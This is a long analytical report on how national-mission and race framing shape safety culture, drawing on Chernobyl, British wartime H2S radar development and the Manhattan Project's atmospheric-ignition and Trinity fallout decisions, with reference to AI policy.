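# How national-mission framing affects safety culture, from wartime radar to government-partnered AI

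## What mission framing and safety culture mean, and how their link can be studied

President Donald Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), started a national programme of artificial intelligence (AI) for science. It called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that members of his administration also compared the programme's scale to that of the Apollo Moon programme. Such comparisons revive the old question of whether people who think they are working on a matter of national survival take more risks, object less and check less.

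Governments have several times run crash programmes, which are technical projects given exceptional money, authority and priority to meet an early deadline. When one has an accident, haste is the obvious explanation and may be the right one. Testing that explanation requires two concepts, mission framing and safety culture, and care about what old records can prove.

### Mission framing

Mission framing means presenting a project as a national task whose success outweighs ordinary considerations. Its two parts are urgency framing, the claim that delay is the main danger, and dominance framing, the claim that a rival must not reach the goal first.

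The investor Marc Andreessen gave a pure example of dominance framing in an essay against AI safety regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes his claim that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" while the West does not. The risk he describes has no deadline, so a Chinese victory in twenty years would be as bad as one next year.

One argument relevant to urgency framing comes from the political scientist Sarah Kreps in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Kreps argues that the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches capable people at most mental tasks) come largely from the long, ambiguous period before it arrives, because ambiguity makes miscalculation more likely. Her argument depends on how long that period lasts, regardless of who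 wins the race. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that rapid development is already driving developers to cut corners.

Politicians usually combine the two claims. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2024 recommendation by a US government commission on China for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which combines urgency with rivalry. The claims are still worth separating because they should behave differently when circumstances change. Dominance framing loses its justification if the rival gives up, but a mission can be urgent without a rival, as in an epidemic.

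Describing work as a race is also different from facing a real competitor. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) treats the risks of the race narrative separately from those of actual competition, and lists corner-cutting on safety and governance as a possible result. Engineers can hurry because they have a real competitor, even if nobody gives speeches about a race, or because of such speeches, even when the competitor is far behind.

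The closest academic theory to mission framing is securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others in Copenhagen developed in the 1990s. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), political actors construct an issue as an urgent threat to existence, which leads to responses outside normal legal and political control. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that security framing in AI policy turns choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival. Mission framing is somewhat wider, because a mission can also rest on a hope, such as a cure. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) finds that securitisation theory explains why AI reached the security agenda but is of limited help in explaining how institutions then act on the threat. This report is about that later stage, between a president's speech and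 a technician's decision, which is the subject of the literature on safety culture.

### Safety culture

That term comes from the inquiry into the explosion of 26 April 1986 at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advised the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), set out the findings in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). The reactor exploded during a test of whether a turbine generator, spinning down after its steam supply stopped, could power essential systems until the diesel generators took over. Electrical specialists initiated the test, and staff seem to have presumed that it would not affect reactor safety. They paid little attention to its safety implications and went ahead without formal approval from the station's safety group.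 INSAG concluded that plants needed a "nuclear safety culture" in addition to properly reviewed procedures.

The phrase "safety culture" spread before anyone had defined it exactly. INSAG defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure "as an overriding priority" that "nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by their significance". Managers provide one half of it through policy, money, reporting lines and rewards, and staff provide the other by questioning what they are about to do, working carefully and telling others what they find. INSAG stated explicitly that safety should, if necessary, override "the demands of production or project schedules".

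Other industries adopted the idea of safety culture, as Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, noted in his foreword to the agency's *INSAG-15* (2002). By 2016 the IAEA's definition, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), covered "protection and safety" in general and no longer mentioned nuclear plants.

INSAG's definition of safety culture is less useful for comparing projects because only organisations that give safety proper attention meet it. An organisation that neglects safety has no safety culture under this definition, rather than a bad one, and INSAG later wrote of a "lack of safety culture" in the Soviet nuclear industry. A neutral definition works better for comparison. In this sense, safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how much attention an organisation gives to safety when other goals compete, so every organisation has one, good or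 bad.

Mission framing ranks the success of the project above ordinary considerations, while INSAG's ideal ranks safety above the schedule. These priorities conflict when a test is late and somebody has a doubt. But mission framing can also help safety, because leaders who believe that failure would be a national disaster have a strong reason to avoid accidents, and a crash programme has the money to hire good engineers and pay for extra tests. We need evidence to determine which effect is larger.

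### What to compare: risk tolerance, dissent and safety review

INSAG's members expected every nuclear organisation to respond to their advice with "But this is what we do already", so they looked for tangible signs of intangible attitudes. Historians rely even more on such signs, for example a written waiver, because they can seldom question the staff.

**Risk tolerance** is the size and kind of harm that decision makers accept, knowingly or not, to reach a goal. The best evidence of it is a written limit that someone later relaxed. If a manager waives the radiation dose limit for a group of workers and cites the production date, researchers can link the extra risk to urgency. If the manager gives no reason, they can only guess at that link.

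A high risk does not by itself show a poor safety culture. Suppose that a safety check would lower the probability of an accident by Δp, that the accident would do harm H, and that the delay would cost D, with H and D in the same units. Skipping the check is then reasonable when

D > Δp × H.

Urgency framing raises D. Sometimes D really is enormous, and taking the risk may then be right. Safety culture begins to suffer when people stop estimating Δp and H, or lower their estimates because D looks so large. Records of how managers reached a decision, and of whether the risk fell on the people who decided or on workers and neighbours who had no say, are therefore more useful than the size of the risk alone. People can also come to accept a risk without deciding to, through what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance, in which a known fault gradually becomes acceptable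 because it has not yet caused disaster.

**Dissent** is an objection from someone inside a project, made through the project's own channels or outside them. A useful record of it includes the date, the addressee and any answer. When managers discuss a warning and reject it with reasons, the channel is working, even if they turn out to be wrong. A warning that gets no reply suggests the channel isn't working.

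Chernobyl-type Soviet reactors provide a case of the second kind, although it concerned a technical finding rather than an objection. In 1983, observations at the Ignalina plant showed that an emergency shutdown could initially strengthen the chain reaction. The control rods had graphite sections below their absorbing sections, and when a fully withdrawn rod started to descend, the graphite displaced neutron-absorbing water from the bottom of the core. INSAG reported in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) that nobody corrected the fault, introduced a compensating measure or followed up on informing the plants. Interpretation is much less certain when the files contain no warnings, because staff may have said nothing either because they agreed or because they were afraid.

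**Safety review** is a formal check, before a step is taken, of whether it is safe enough. The main questions are who carried out the review, whether the reviewers answered to the manager responsible for the schedule, and whether they had stop authority, the recognised power to halt a test, launch or release on safety grounds. A subtler sign is reclassification, where someone puts a dangerous step in a category that needs no review, so that even a process with strict rules misses it. Roughly this happened at Chernobyl, where staff treated their test as purely electrical. The plan specified a reactor power of 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat, but the operators could not hold that level and went ahead at about 200 without approval for the change.

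These three need separate treatment because they can vary independently. For example, a project may accept great danger after hearing every objection, or hold elaborate reviews in which everyone knows what answer the director wants.

### Four difficulties of inference

*Disasters leave better records than quiet successes.* More than 500 experts from 62 countries went to Vienna in August 1986 to hear about Chernobyl. According to the IAEA's 1992 report, a 1975 accident at a reactor of the same type in Leningrad apparently received no thorough analysis, though some specialists later considered it a precursor. When a cautious engineer postpones a test for a week, the only record may be a changed date.

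A hypothetical example shows the problem with studying only accidents. Of 100 urgent projects, 50 skip a safety review. Ten of those 50 have accidents, as do two of the 50 that held the review. An investigator who studies the 12 accidents will find a skipped review in ten of them, or 83 per cent, and may well blame the deadline. But the investigator doesn't know how often unhurried projects skip reviews. If they also skip half, urgency made no difference to how often reviews were skipped, however dangerous skipping them was. Researchers therefore also need to study cases that ended well, and the uneventful years of cases that ended badly.

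*Hindsight makes past warnings look clearer than they were.* Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) is the classic study of this. American officials had many signs of a coming Japanese attack in 1941, but the signs that look unmistakable now were mixed in with many irrelevant and contradictory reports. A fair count of warnings therefore has to include warnings of events that never happened.

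Hindsight can even lead investigators to blame operators for breaking a rule that did not exist. The IAEA's 1986 report stated that safety procedures at Chernobyl forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts, which made it look as if the operators had simply broken the rules. Six years later INSAG withdrew the point: "There should have been such a proscription, but there was none". The mistake came from the Soviet account, which put nearly all the blame on the operators, so hindsight was not the only cause. Still, INSAG and its assisting experts had found that account plausible and had not tried to construct others. According to *Three Decades after Chernobyl*, the revised account rarely appears in the literature on the accident.

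*Mission framing comes with secrecy, money and new technology.* The Genesis order, for example, sets rules on classification and vetting for work on a young technology. Each of these factors can cause harm on its own. New machines fail even when people aren't rushing. Secrecy can keep the people who understand a hazard away from those who face it, and it does other damage too. *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), an American Institute of Physics bulletin, reports the conclusions of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a US government panel on Cold War experiments. The committee judged that the physical harm was probably smaller than the harm from the initial secrecy and the later failures to deal honestly with the public.

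Chernobyl is a useful control because the fatal test took place in peacetime, before a routine overhaul, with no rival to beat. INSAG nevertheless found deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear organisations, and regulators too weak to resist pressure for production. Ordinary output targets were apparently enough to produce these failings. To show that mission framing adds something, researchers would ideally compare the same organisation before and after the framing changed, or two parts of one secret project with different deadlines. Such comparisons are seldom available, but experiments can help a little. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a two-player race in which people chose between safe and unsafe development while the experimenters varied the risk. This setting removes the complications of secrecy and budgets,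 but its stakes are far lower than those of a war.

*Ignorance of a hazard can look like indifference to it.* Before the Vienna meeting, the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported some analysts' speculation that Soviet authorities had knowingly given up some safety to hold down operating costs. They may have, but a flaw in a reactor is poor evidence of what its designers intended. A memorandum weighing cost against safety would be far better evidence. A single accident can also involve both ignorance and something closer to indifference. The operators at Chernobyl did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident. Some designers and regulators did receive information about the earlier warning signs, but they did not fully understand it and essentially ignored it.

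Older cases are harder to judge because standards change. The radiation committee found it difficult to say which standards should apply to conduct thirty or fifty years earlier, and began by establishing how far the standards of that time differed from its own. For a wartime exposure, the equivalent first step is to establish what physicians believed about the dose at the time, before turning to what they believe now. Even if nobody knew of the danger, the mission may still have contributed to the harm, because a hurried project can fail to run the study that would have revealed it. The evidence then includes what the project's staff could have learned in time and whether anyone asked for the time to learn it.

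## Wartime radar in Britain and the United States, 1940 to 1945

Late in 1941 the Royal Air Force (RAF) was bombing Germany by night and mostly missing. Churchill, in *The Hinge of Fate: Use of Radar in Aerial Bombing* (1950), recalled an inquiry that found two-thirds of crews failed to strike within five miles of the target. The remedy was H2S, an airborne radar that swept a beam over the ground below and displayed the echoes on a screen as a rough map. Towns, open land and water gave different echoes, so a crew could find a city through cloud without any signal from Britain. H2S depended on the cavity magnetron, a valve that John Randall and Harry Boot had built at the University of Birmingham in 1940. It produced thousands of watts at a wavelength of about nine centimetres, short enough for an aerial under a bomber to form a narrow beam. The British hoped that Germany had nothing like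 it. According to Brittain (1985), in *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age*, they at first hesitated to show it even to the Americans because they feared German intelligence would get the design.

H2S was designed to make the bombing of cities more effective. RAF crews used it to mark targets in the July 1943 raids on Hamburg, which killed about 45,000 people, mostly civilians. Safety culture concerns harm that a project does by accident, so it does not cover those deaths.

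### Risk tolerance: the Halifax crash and the October deadline

On 7 June 1942 the Halifax bomber V9977 took off from Defford in Worcestershire carrying the only working H2S radar set. The Telecommunications Research Establishment (TRE), the government laboratory developing the radar, had spent the weekend meeting with engineers from EMI, which was to manufacture it. Bernard Lovell, who led the H2S group, recalled in Web of Stories' *Continued testing with the Halifax and tragedy strikes* that Alan Blumlein of EMI asked whether his team could go up and see the set working. An engine caught fire, part of the right wing broke away as the pilot tried to land, and all eleven people aboard died. They included Blumlein, known as the inventor of stereophonic recording, two of his EMI colleagues and the TRE scientist Geoffrey Hensby. Lovell searched the wreck that night and could recognise only the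 magnetron.

The RAF's investigators reported on 1 July. According to BAAA, an archive of aircraft accidents, they traced the fire to a nut in the valve gear of the outer right engine, which an RAF fitter had tightened badly while inspecting the engine about three hours before the crash. The nut worked loose, a valve stem broke and burning fuel escaped. That finding includes no shortened inspection, pressure on the fitter or anything else that ties the mistake to haste. W. H. Sleigh, formerly of the radar establishment, reinvestigated the crash in the 1980s and found that the pilot had flown the Halifax for only 13 hours, and that the fuel cut-off controls were far behind the cockpit. Both made the fire harder to survive, but neither is evidence that the radar programme hurried the flight.

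The programme's one avoidable weakness was putting its only working set in the same aircraft as several of the people who understood it best. Urgency may have contributed. The government had ordered 200 sets from EMI while TRE was still struggling to make one work well, so EMI's designers had a pressing reason to see the prototype in the air. This is an inference, though, and engineers on an unhurried project might have asked for the same flight.

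The most explicit pressure came after the crash and so cannot have caused it. On 3 July Churchill called Lovell, his superior Philip Dee and Isaac Shoenberg, EMI's head of research, to Downing Street and demanded two squadrons with H2S by October. In Web of Stories' *A meeting with Winston Churchill and Robert Renwick*, Lovell recalled that Shoenberg said EMI could not possibly make 200 sets by then, even with all the details. Churchill replied, "we don't have objections in this room". When Lovell pointed out that they had just lost the bomber carrying the only equipment, Churchill answered that the RAF had lost thirty over Cologne the night before, and sent them to an anteroom until they could say how they would do it. Lovell told this story in 2007, and the thousand-bomber raid on Cologne had taken place in May, so the wording may not be exact, but the order for two squadrons by October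 is not in doubt.

Shoenberg was right about the date. By the end of 1942 only 50 of the 200 sets existed, and 24 aircraft in two squadrons carried H2S. Thirteen of them set out for Hamburg on 30 January 1943, and six reached the target with their sets still working. The impossible deadline may still have produced the radar sooner than a realistic one would have, but we have no second programme to compare it with.

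Churchill explained in his memoirs that too much time on experiment would delay manufacture, and therefore accurate bombing. The developers used existing plugs and sockets rather than wait for better connectors. This left lethal voltages exposed at the ends of many cables, endangering the people who handled the sets. The schedule explains that hazard far better than it explains the loose nut. Reliability also suffered. Until July 1943 equipment failure spoiled about 30 per cent of H2S sorties, and in October it still spoiled 16 per cent.

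### Risk tolerance: flying the magnetron over Germany

The danger that Germany would capture a magnetron received much more attention than any danger to the people building the radar. The valve was largely a solid block of copper, so neither a crash nor a small explosive charge would reliably destroy it. The government therefore banned magnetrons from flights over enemy territory and told the developers to use a klystron, a more fragile valve whose principles the Germans probably knew already. Engineers raised the klystron's power to between 5 and 10 kilowatts within a few months, but a klystron set could still detect a town at only about 10 miles, compared with 35 for a magnetron set at the same height.

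On 15 July 1942, twelve days after the Downing Street meeting, the Secretary of State for Air, Archibald Sinclair, stopped work on the klystron. Lovell, in *Continued work on H2S*, thought that his side had by then persuaded Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, that the klystron would never be an adequate substitute for the magnetron. Sinclair let the two squadrons fit magnetrons but put off deciding whether they could fly them over Germany until he could see how the war was going. The developers tried to build a charge that would destroy the magnetron. Their most successful trial blew a ten-foot hole in the side of a German Ju 88 aircraft, but an expert could still work out the magnetron's dimensions from the fragments.

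American scientists also objected. In *The Americans' reaction to the magnetron*, Lovell described an unpleasant visit from a deputation that included the physicists Isidor Rabi and Edward Purcell. They thought the magnetron could win the war, feared that Germany would use it against the Allies, and said that H2S did not work in any case. Churchill released the magnetron to Bomber Command in September, but by Lovell's account Sinclair kept the squadrons away from enemy territory until the Russians held the line of the Volga. Lovell did not explain this condition, but presumably a Germany that had beaten the Soviet Union could have used both the captured technology and most of its air force against Britain.

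The German defeat at Stalingrad satisfied Sinclair, and the first raid followed on 30 January 1943. Its planners had to expect an early capture. From January to April 1943 Bomber Command lost about 4 per cent of its sorties. If H2S aircraft ran the same risk, independently of one another, the chance of losing at least one out of 13 in a raid was

1 − 0.96¹³ ≈ 0.41,

and over three such raids it was about 80 per cent. In the event, a German night fighter shot down a Stirling bomber carrying H2S near Rotterdam on the night of 2 to 3 February.

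Bauer (2009), in *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology*, followed the German response through the minutes of the committee that dealt with the find. The committee first met on 22 February and decided to build six copies of H2S, later raised to 20, and receivers that could pick up its transmissions, the most promising of which was called Naxos. By mid-March German engineers had compared a captured magnetron with a copy of their own. Making magnetrons in quantity was harder. In June two manufacturers together delivered about five a week. Around the start of September the main production workshop was in ruins, and the electronics firm Telefunken had to restart at no more than five a month. The H2S team had predicted a delay of two years, and Germany's own magnetron radar for night fighters was not ready until early 1945.

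Naxos alarmed the RAF in 1944, when some people wanted to give up H2S because enemy fighters might home in on it. Dudley Saward, Bomber Command's liaison officer with the radar teams, found that losses had fallen from 4 to 2 per cent of sorties while Naxos was in service. A new display that warned crews of approaching fighters was introduced over the same period, so the fall does not prove that Naxos was harmless.

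On this evidence the British weighed the risk. They accepted a worse radar for months to avoid it, tested ways to reduce it, and attached a condition to the first flight. Urgency helped overturn a restriction, but only after an argument in which the opponents had real standing. Coastal Command, which hunted submarines, needed the magnetron too and stood to suffer if the Germans learned to detect it. Mission framing let each side say it was serving the war, because urgency framing favoured using the magnetron at once and dominance framing favoured keeping it from the Germans. The weakest step was to equip the squadrons before deciding whether they could fly, because by January a refusal would have wasted much work.

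The argument over "Window", strips of metallised paper that filled enemy radar screens with false echoes, went much the same way. According to Churchill, in *The Hinge of Fate: "Window" Reduces Bomber Losses* (1950), Bomber Command wanted to use it at once, while Fighter Command feared that German bombers would copy it. Trials succeeded early in 1942, but Churchill and his commanders did not agree to use it until June 1943, when German imitation could no longer affect the operations in Sicily. Bomber losses then fell to nearly half their previous level for some months.

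The case that the long caution over the magnetron was a mistake relies on hindsight and a doubtful assumption. In *A secret report by Hackenberg on the cavity magnetron*, Lovell said that a German engineer's report of February 1943 described the device as a copy of a Russian patent. Lovell later obtained the Soviet papers and concluded that scientists in Leningrad had built a comparable magnetron in the 1930s. Sinclair could not have read the German report in 1942, because the engineer wrote it the following year. In *My paper on the story of the magnetron*, Lovell also calculated that secrecy delayed the equipment by six months and led to the loss of nearly a million tons of merchant shipping, because Coastal Command could have moved sooner to a wavelength that U-boats could not detect. He added that this was "just calculation". It assumes that usable sets would have been available six months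 earlier, which is doubtful because the makers struggled to finish 50 by December.

### Dissent

Bournemouth University's *A.P.Rowe and his 'Sunday Soviets'* describes how A. P. Rowe, the head of TRE, began in 1940 to invite senior military men to meet informally with his scientists and engineers on Sundays. Rowe's managers encouraged even the most junior staff to contribute ideas. The main decision makers attended, so they could adopt a good idea on the spot. The meetings started in a hotel in Swanage, moved with TRE to Malvern in 1942 and continued until the end of the war.

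Several things probably protected this talk. Rowe convened the meetings, so a junior engineer who spoke up was doing what the head of the laboratory wanted. The officers came because they needed working equipment, so a scientist who told them about a fault was helping them. Everyone could also discuss secret work with other groups, which compartmentalization discouraged in the American atomic project.

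The protection had limits. The Sunday Soviets were for discussing ideas, and nothing indicates that a junior engineer ever used one to stop a flight or had the authority to do so. People outside the laboratory had no such opportunity. When Lovell and his colleagues went to Handley Page, which made the Halifax, the chief designer was outraged that they wanted to hang a large radar housing under an aircraft built for speed. They had orders not to tell him what it was for, and he was overruled because the programme had national priority.

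Decision makers were also present at Downing Street, but their presence did not help Shoenberg. He objected to the date, which Churchill had chosen himself and would not discuss. Churchill did provide a way to report other problems. He appointed Robert Renwick, the chairman of a London electricity company, to take charge and report directly to him, and Lovell said in Web of Stories that Renwick telephoned nearly every day to ask about news and problems. The team could therefore expect the prime minister's help if it reported a missing component, but there was no use in reporting that October was impossible.

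Technical doubts were taken more seriously. In 1942 almost as many people thought H2S would fail as believed in it. In late September, under severe pressure and with the October deadline close, the developers still ran statistical trials, in which representatives of the sceptics took part. The trials tested whether echoes on the screen matched real objects, and whether an observer who steered towards the strongest echo would reach something worth bombing.

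Urgency had nearly prevented the work from getting that far. In 1940, as the German army advanced on Paris, Rowe received an order from the highest level to put all his staff on existing equipment. Lovell recalled that Rowe's deputy, W. B. Lewis, persuaded Rowe to let a small group carry on with centimetre-wave radar anyway. The dissent succeeded because Rowe quietly departed from the order. Lovell was one of the people Lewis had protected, and historians hear less about the wartime side projects that managers protected but that came to nothing.

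### Safety review

Radar also exposed its operators to powerful beams of a little-known kind of radiation. Some American servicemen feared baldness or sterility, and Time magazine reported that a few demanded lead pants. *Early Research on the Biological Effects of Microwave Radiation* (Cook, Steneck and colleagues, 1980) traces how the armed forces responded. In 1942 the forces turned to the US Navy's Bureau of Medicine and Surgery, for which the radio engineer J. B. Trevor reported that the only danger was soft ionising radiation, a by-product of the valves that simple shielding would stop. Other official advisers compared radar with diathermy, a treatment that heats tissue with radio waves. They wrote that, in the worst case, a person directly in front of the most powerful radar would absorb about as much power as a diathermy patient. But nobody controlled which part of a technician near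 an aerial was heated, or for how long, as a doctor does for a patient.

Three studies followed. The first covered 45 civilians who worked on experimental radar at the Naval Research Laboratory. Two pharmacist's mates (junior medical staff) monitored them for twelve months. Lieutenant Commander L. Eugene Daily published the results in 1943. Apart from headaches and a flushed feeling, he found no clinical evidence of damage. Cook and colleagues judged the blood counts crude, the physical examinations sketchy and the table on marriage and children uninformative.

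In one Army Air Force study, researchers exposed 13 male guinea pigs to radar for three hours a day over 51 to 53 days, then bred them with females and examined their tissues. They saw no effect. The other Army Air Force study, published in December 1945, looked at the blood of exposed personnel. It found significantly more young red cells than in the unexposed comparison group but treated the difference as normal. Cook and colleagues doubted that its conclusion of no harm was fully justified.

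The small samples alone made these results weak. If none of 45 people shows an injury, the true rate could still be as high as 6 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For 13 guinea pigs, the figure is about 21 per cent. Both limits assume that the examiners would have noticed the injury and that it appeared during the study, but a year is too short for slow diseases to appear.

Later findings were mixed. In 1948 two groups reported clouded eye lenses in animals after direct exposure to microwaves, and one also found testicular damage in rats. *Time-dependent hematological changes in workers exposed to electromagnetic fields* (1995) reanalysed a wartime study of radar and radio workers and found that white blood cell counts rose with the length of exposure but stayed within the normal range. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Potential Health Effects from Exposure to PAVE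 PAWS* (2005) quotes the conclusion of a long-term study of US Navy veterans that radar had "little effect on mortality", and notes that such studies did not measure exposure. The wartime reassurance may have been roughly right about deaths, but the studies behind it could not have established that.

Mission framing only partly explains how thin the wartime studies were. According to Cook and colleagues, the Army Air Force did its research mainly for morale, because commanders wanted to dispel rumours. The reviewers belonged to the services that needed the radar, the equipment was already in use, and none of the studies came with authority to withdraw it. But most medical researchers had decided by the late 1930s that radio waves affected the body only through heat, so the comparison with diathermy followed from peacetime medicine. Nor was there much more urgency about the hazard after the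 war. Serious research funding became available only about five years after the findings of 1948.

### Did pressure make British teams persist?

In *The situation with the Americans and the cavity magnetron*, Lovell believed that the "enormous pressure of war in England" gave the British a drive to make a crude system useful that did not exist in America. The Americans had tested a radar similar to the British one in 1942 and failed to make it work. On the day of the first Hamburg raid, Dee received a letter from a British colleague in America who had failed completely with the system there and suggested some real scientific investigation.

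The best evidence for his view is that the United States made little progress until it had a pressing need, and then progressed quickly. In the summer of 1943 American bombers suffered terrible losses over Germany, and their commander urgently asked for H2S. TRE fitted it to some of his aircraft. American scientists then quickly produced H2X, an excellent version at a wavelength of three centimetres, and bombers were using it by October.

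But the United States had been at war since December 1941, and Cook and colleagues write that its radar research had the same high priority as the atomic bomb, so the Americans were hardly working at a peacetime pace. Technical differences could account for much of the early failure. In Britain, the radar performed much worse when the developers moved it from a small Blenheim aircraft to a Halifax, which flew higher and needed a redesigned scanner. The pressure in Britain also did harm by making careful experiments difficult in the spring of 1942. Lovell asked both Rabi and Rabi's biographer why the American tests had failed and never got a satisfactory answer, so he supplied his own explanation, in which he had an obvious stake.

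The facts better support a narrower claim, that American work sped up when the airmen who would use the radar knew they needed it and asked for it. British scientists had been hearing such requests from Bomber Command since 1941. Scientists and the people who will use their work can have this kind of contact without a threat of invasion.

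## The Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1946

Lovell thought that American radar scientists lacked the pressure that drove the British, but the physicists who built the atomic bomb did feel such pressure. *The atomic bomb* (2026) notes that many of them were Jewish refugees from Nazism, which gave the work a strong moral purpose. The physicists also feared that Germany had a head start. General Leslie Groves of the US Army ran the project. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and J. Robert Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) estimates that the project employed one in every thousand Americans at its peak.

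### Risk tolerance: could a bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group of theorists at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide fast enough can fuse and release energy. If a bomb made enough of them fuse, the energy might heat the next layer of air until it fused too, and the reaction might spread around the world. Oppenheimer went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, while Hans Bethe, the group's authority on fusion, checked the idea. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and quickly convincing the others.

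Teller and Emil Konopinski then studied the problem in more detail. They concluded in December 1943 that the safety factor was at least 60, according to *The Trinity Test*, a draft history from the US Centers for Disease Control. The best-known version of the argument is LA-602, a report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller that Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released. They wrote it in 1946, a year after the first test, so it is better evidence of their reasoning than of what anyone knew before the test.

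Their method was to compare two rates. Fusion adds energy to hot air. The nuclei pass that energy to electrons, which radiate it away, and because air is transparent most of the radiation escapes. The safety factor is

S = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain,

and the reaction can spread only where S is below 1. Wherever they lacked measurements, the three men deliberately chose the more dangerous assumption. They supposed, for example, that nitrogen nuclei react as often as their size allows and release 17.7 million electron volts each time. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. S did fall to low single figures at a temperature of about 10 million electron volts, but heating enough air to that point would have required a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. At that scale, collisions between electrons and light would drain away still more energy. They nevertheless ended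 by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

The story that Compton accepted a definite risk comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, whose 1959 article in *The American Weekly* described a conversation with him. According to the passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and "Calculation proved the figures slightly less". *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2002) notes that LA-602 contains no such probability, nor any result from which one could derive it. A ratio of losses to gains shows whether a fire can spread, but not the probability that it will. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number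 up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations.

Compton may not have given the figure at all. Kent thinks he probably did, because Compton apparently never corrected Buck. In *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, published in Nautilus, Philip Ball questions how much of the interview took place, since many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. At most, the figure is evidence of how Compton thought about the risk fourteen years after the test.

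As an attitude it is less strange than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the expected loss would have been

3 × 10⁻⁶ × 2.3 × 10⁹ ≈ 7,000 deaths,

which is fewer than the war caused on an average day. That sum leaves out everyone not yet born. Kent argues that, even without counting them, normal policy on radiation hazards would require a risk of catastrophe no higher than about one in 10¹⁵ a year. He was writing about peacetime physics experiments, though, where delay costs little. And Buck also quoted Compton as saying that slavery under the Nazis would be better than running the chance of ending mankind, which is hard to reconcile with accepting any odds at all.

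The episode looks sillier in hindsight than it did at the time. Soon after the war, Time reported that Bethe had told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Bethe (1946) called public concern about it "very well taken", but by 1991 he was calling it "absolute nonsense".

So urgency did not stop these physicists from investigating the worst thing their bomb could do, but the weak point was who checked their answer. Ord objects that secrecy ruled out external review, and that scientists whose country stood to gain from the bomb were open to motivated thinking. He cites the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when Los Alamos scientists wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing and got an explosion three times as large as they had predicted. An overlooked reaction could in principle have invalidated the ignition calculation too. But the Bravo team was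 trying to predict the yield accurately, whereas Konopinski and Teller deliberately overestimated the danger and still found a large margin of safety.

### Risk tolerance: fallout from the Trinity test

Radioactive dust from the first test, code-named Trinity, was far more likely to hurt someone, and the project treated it less carefully. Weeks before the test, the Los Alamos scientists Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee warned of a "definite danger" that dust would fall on nearby towns and force people to leave. They estimated that someone in the area could receive about 22 roentgens (r, a unit of radiation exposure) within hours, when the official safety standard was 0.1 r a day. Hirschfelder later recalled that very few people believed them. The National Security Archive (2024) has published many of the declassified documents.

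James Nolan, a Los Alamos doctor, took a plan for monitoring and evacuation to Groves, who asked whether he was a "Hearst propagandist". An evacuation would attract the press, and Groves cared above all about secrecy. Stafford Warren, a more senior medical officer, had to persuade Groves to approve the plan. Groves's wish to avoid lawsuits seems to have helped the plan more than any concern for people living nearby.

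Nolan had started from the premise that nobody should receive more than 5 r in one exposure. Six days before the test, Oppenheimer approved evacuation only if a person's total dose would reach 60 to 100 r, at least twelve times as much. Secrecy explains this change better than the test date does. Every evacuation needed a cover story, and the planners had written a press release about gas shells in an exploded ammunition dump. Evacuations could not have delayed the test, because soldiers would have moved people after the explosion.

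Urgency had a clearer effect on the date of the Trinity test. Secretary of War Henry Stimson was due at the Potsdam conference with the Soviet Union and Britain on 16 July 1945, and according to the CDC history, Groves asked for a test on the 14th so that the result would be known by then. The test team wanted the 17th. They settled on the 16th, the first day all the parts would be ready. Jack Hubbard, the meteorologist, had forecast the best weather for the 18th to the 21st. He expected thunderstorms on the 16th but agreed that the test could go ahead. Louis Hempelmann, who led the medical group, remembered "feverish activity" to adapt the monitoring of towns to whatever wind was blowing. It rained that night, and Groves and Oppenheimer waited an hour and a half for it to stop.

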